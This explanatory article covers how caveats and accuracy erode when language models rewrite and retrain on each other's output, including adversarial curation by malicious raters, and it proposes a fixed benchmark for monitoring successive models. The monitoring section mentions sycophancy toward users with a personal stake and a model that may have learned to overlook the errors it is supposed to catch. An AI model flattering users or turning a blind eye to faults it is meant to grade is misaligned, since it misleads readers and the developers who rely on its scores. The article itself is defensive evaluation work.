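Publishers can prevent some losses without retraining the model. Suppose a model drops a caveat in 1 of every 5 rewrites. If each rewrite starts from the previous one, the caveat has a 33 per cent chance of surviving five rewrites. If the model goes back to the original report each time, the chance stays at 80 per cent. A publisher could therefore store the report with every summary and write each new version from the report. It could also keep the caveats and the source of each claim as separate entries that stay unless an editor deletes them. These steps would address lost caveats and attributions more directly than the prompting remedies already described, but they would not make readers choose the careful version.

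Links to the source let readers check a claim, and Le's analysis suggests they could also protect the supply of reference data. In his model, a correct answer is worth 1 to a person. Finding it independently reduces that value to 0.7, while asking a language model doesn't reduce it. As long as the language model is right more than 70 per cent of the time, more people ask it and fewer find answers themselves. People then write less fresh text, so the next language model is less accurate. If accuracy falls below 70 per cent, people return to finding answers themselves. Accuracy settles at 70 per cent, where people are no better off than they were without the language model.

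The model settles at a higher accuracy when its answers are easy to check. Suppose checking an answer reduces a person's benefit by 0.05, and investigating, which the person does only when the answer is wrong, reduces it by 0.3. The person's average benefit is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.3 × (1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy. Asking without checking gives an average benefit of *a*. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.93, so the model settles at 93 per cent accuracy instead of 70. Le tested this only in simulations, and the result assumes that checking reveals every error. When Jagiello and Hills showed people the original documents again, errors of fact fell sharply but the slant largely remained, so links to sources may do less to correct one-sided emphasis.

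### When more human choice makes things worse

Several of these remedies rely on people choosing better text. For an isolated model, more human choice reliably moves its output towards what people like. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* shows that this can fail when two models train on each other's output. In one experiment with two image models, one model's users preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. The researchers added 2,000 human-chosen images to the 8,000 that the warm-colour model trained on in each round. Its reward rose when 30 per cent or less of its synthetic data came from the other model, but fell when the share was higher.

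Conflicting tastes are one cause, but the paper also gives an example in which human choices initially push in the right direction. One model writes captions for images, and another produces images from captions. Human choices push the captions one unit in a direction users like and one unit in a direction they don't care about. As the models respond to each other, the first push still adds one unit of reward, but the second subtracts 1.5, so the captions end up half a unit worse.

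Something similar could happen to health summaries. If readers choose clearer, shorter summaries, a second model may learn from the shorter ones and produce text with too little context. The first model would then learn from that text and become less clear. This is only an analogy, since the experiments measured reward, not accuracy. A large enough share of real data still kept the system stable and limited how far the reward could move.

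Some people may also choose badly on purpose. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses a loop in which malicious users make a fixed fraction of the choices. The average reward still rises if their preferences correlate positively with those of ordinary users, but it is no longer guaranteed to rise if the correlation is negative.

A small group with strong preferences can have a large effect. Suppose ordinary readers choose accurate summaries 1.2 times as readily as exaggerated ones, while malicious users choose exaggerated summaries five times as readily as accurate ones. Under the retraining rule, exaggerated summaries spread even from a tiny initial share once malicious users make more than 4 per cent of the choices. If malicious users make 10 per cent of the choices, exaggerated summaries settle at 37.5 per cent of output.

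Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. Their proof shows only that the defence is not guaranteed to work, so it may still work in some cases. In the example with 10 per cent malicious choices, exaggeration would still die out if half the training text were accurate reference data. But a developer who does not know how many choices are malicious cannot be sure how much reference data would be enough.

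### Monitoring successive models

Because ratings and clicks can improve while accuracy falls, developers need a test that does not depend on them. They could write a fixed set of reports, have every new model summarise them, and compare its summaries with those of the first model and the previous one. The reports should describe invented studies and events, so that the answers are not already in any model's training data. Each report would contain alarming and reassuring facts of equal importance, and would come with a list of its claims, caveats and sources.

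| Distortion | What to score | Example from the heart study |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Claims with no basis in the report | Doctors urge everyone to give up bacon |
| Exaggeration | Larger numbers, stronger verbs or greater certainty | "Causes" instead of "is linked to" |
| Lost caveats | Listed caveats that are missing | The daily meat-eaters also smoked more |
| Tone | Emotional wording and, separately, the balance of alarming and reassuring facts kept | "Breakfast could be killing you" |

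Each model should summarise every report under several conditions. In one, the user would mention a personal stake, such as having eaten bacon for thirty years, to test for sycophancy. In another, the model would summarise its own summary several times, to reveal losses that don't show after one rewrite. The tests should also include kinds of text outside the model's usual work. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* trained a summarising model and a paraphrasing model entirely on each other's data. Their scores on their usual tasks hardly moved, but each model's behaviour on the other's texts changed.

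The scoring method has to stay fixed too. A newer model from the same loop might have learned to overlook the errors it is supposed to find, so an older model from another family could score every summary while people check a sample. Developers should keep the reports out of training data and add some new ones each time. If a model does much better on the old reports than on the new ones, it has probably overfitted to the old ones.

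Summarising about 1,050 reports once each would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in exaggerated summaries from 5 to 8 per cent. With a weight of 1.2, exaggerated summaries pass 8 per cent of output in the third round, well before they reach half in round 16. Rarer faults need more reports, with about 2,300 needed to detect a rise in inventions from 1 to 2 per cent.

A comparison model trained without text from the loop would help identify the cause. In the news experiment by Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of the rise in right-leaning text also occurred with real data, so synthetic text did not explain the whole rise. Their mathematics experiment shows the risk of relying on a single summary measure. The models got worse at mathematics overall, but the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed over the rounds, which could be mistaken for progress.

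Finally, developers should score the texts that audiences chose as well as the texts that models wrote. Suppose an important caveat is missing from 20 per cent of a model's summaries, 21 per cent of the summaries readers choose, and 30 per cent of the next model's summaries. Readers' choices would then account for one percentage point of the increase and the new model for nine, so the developer should work on how the model summarises before paying for better raters.
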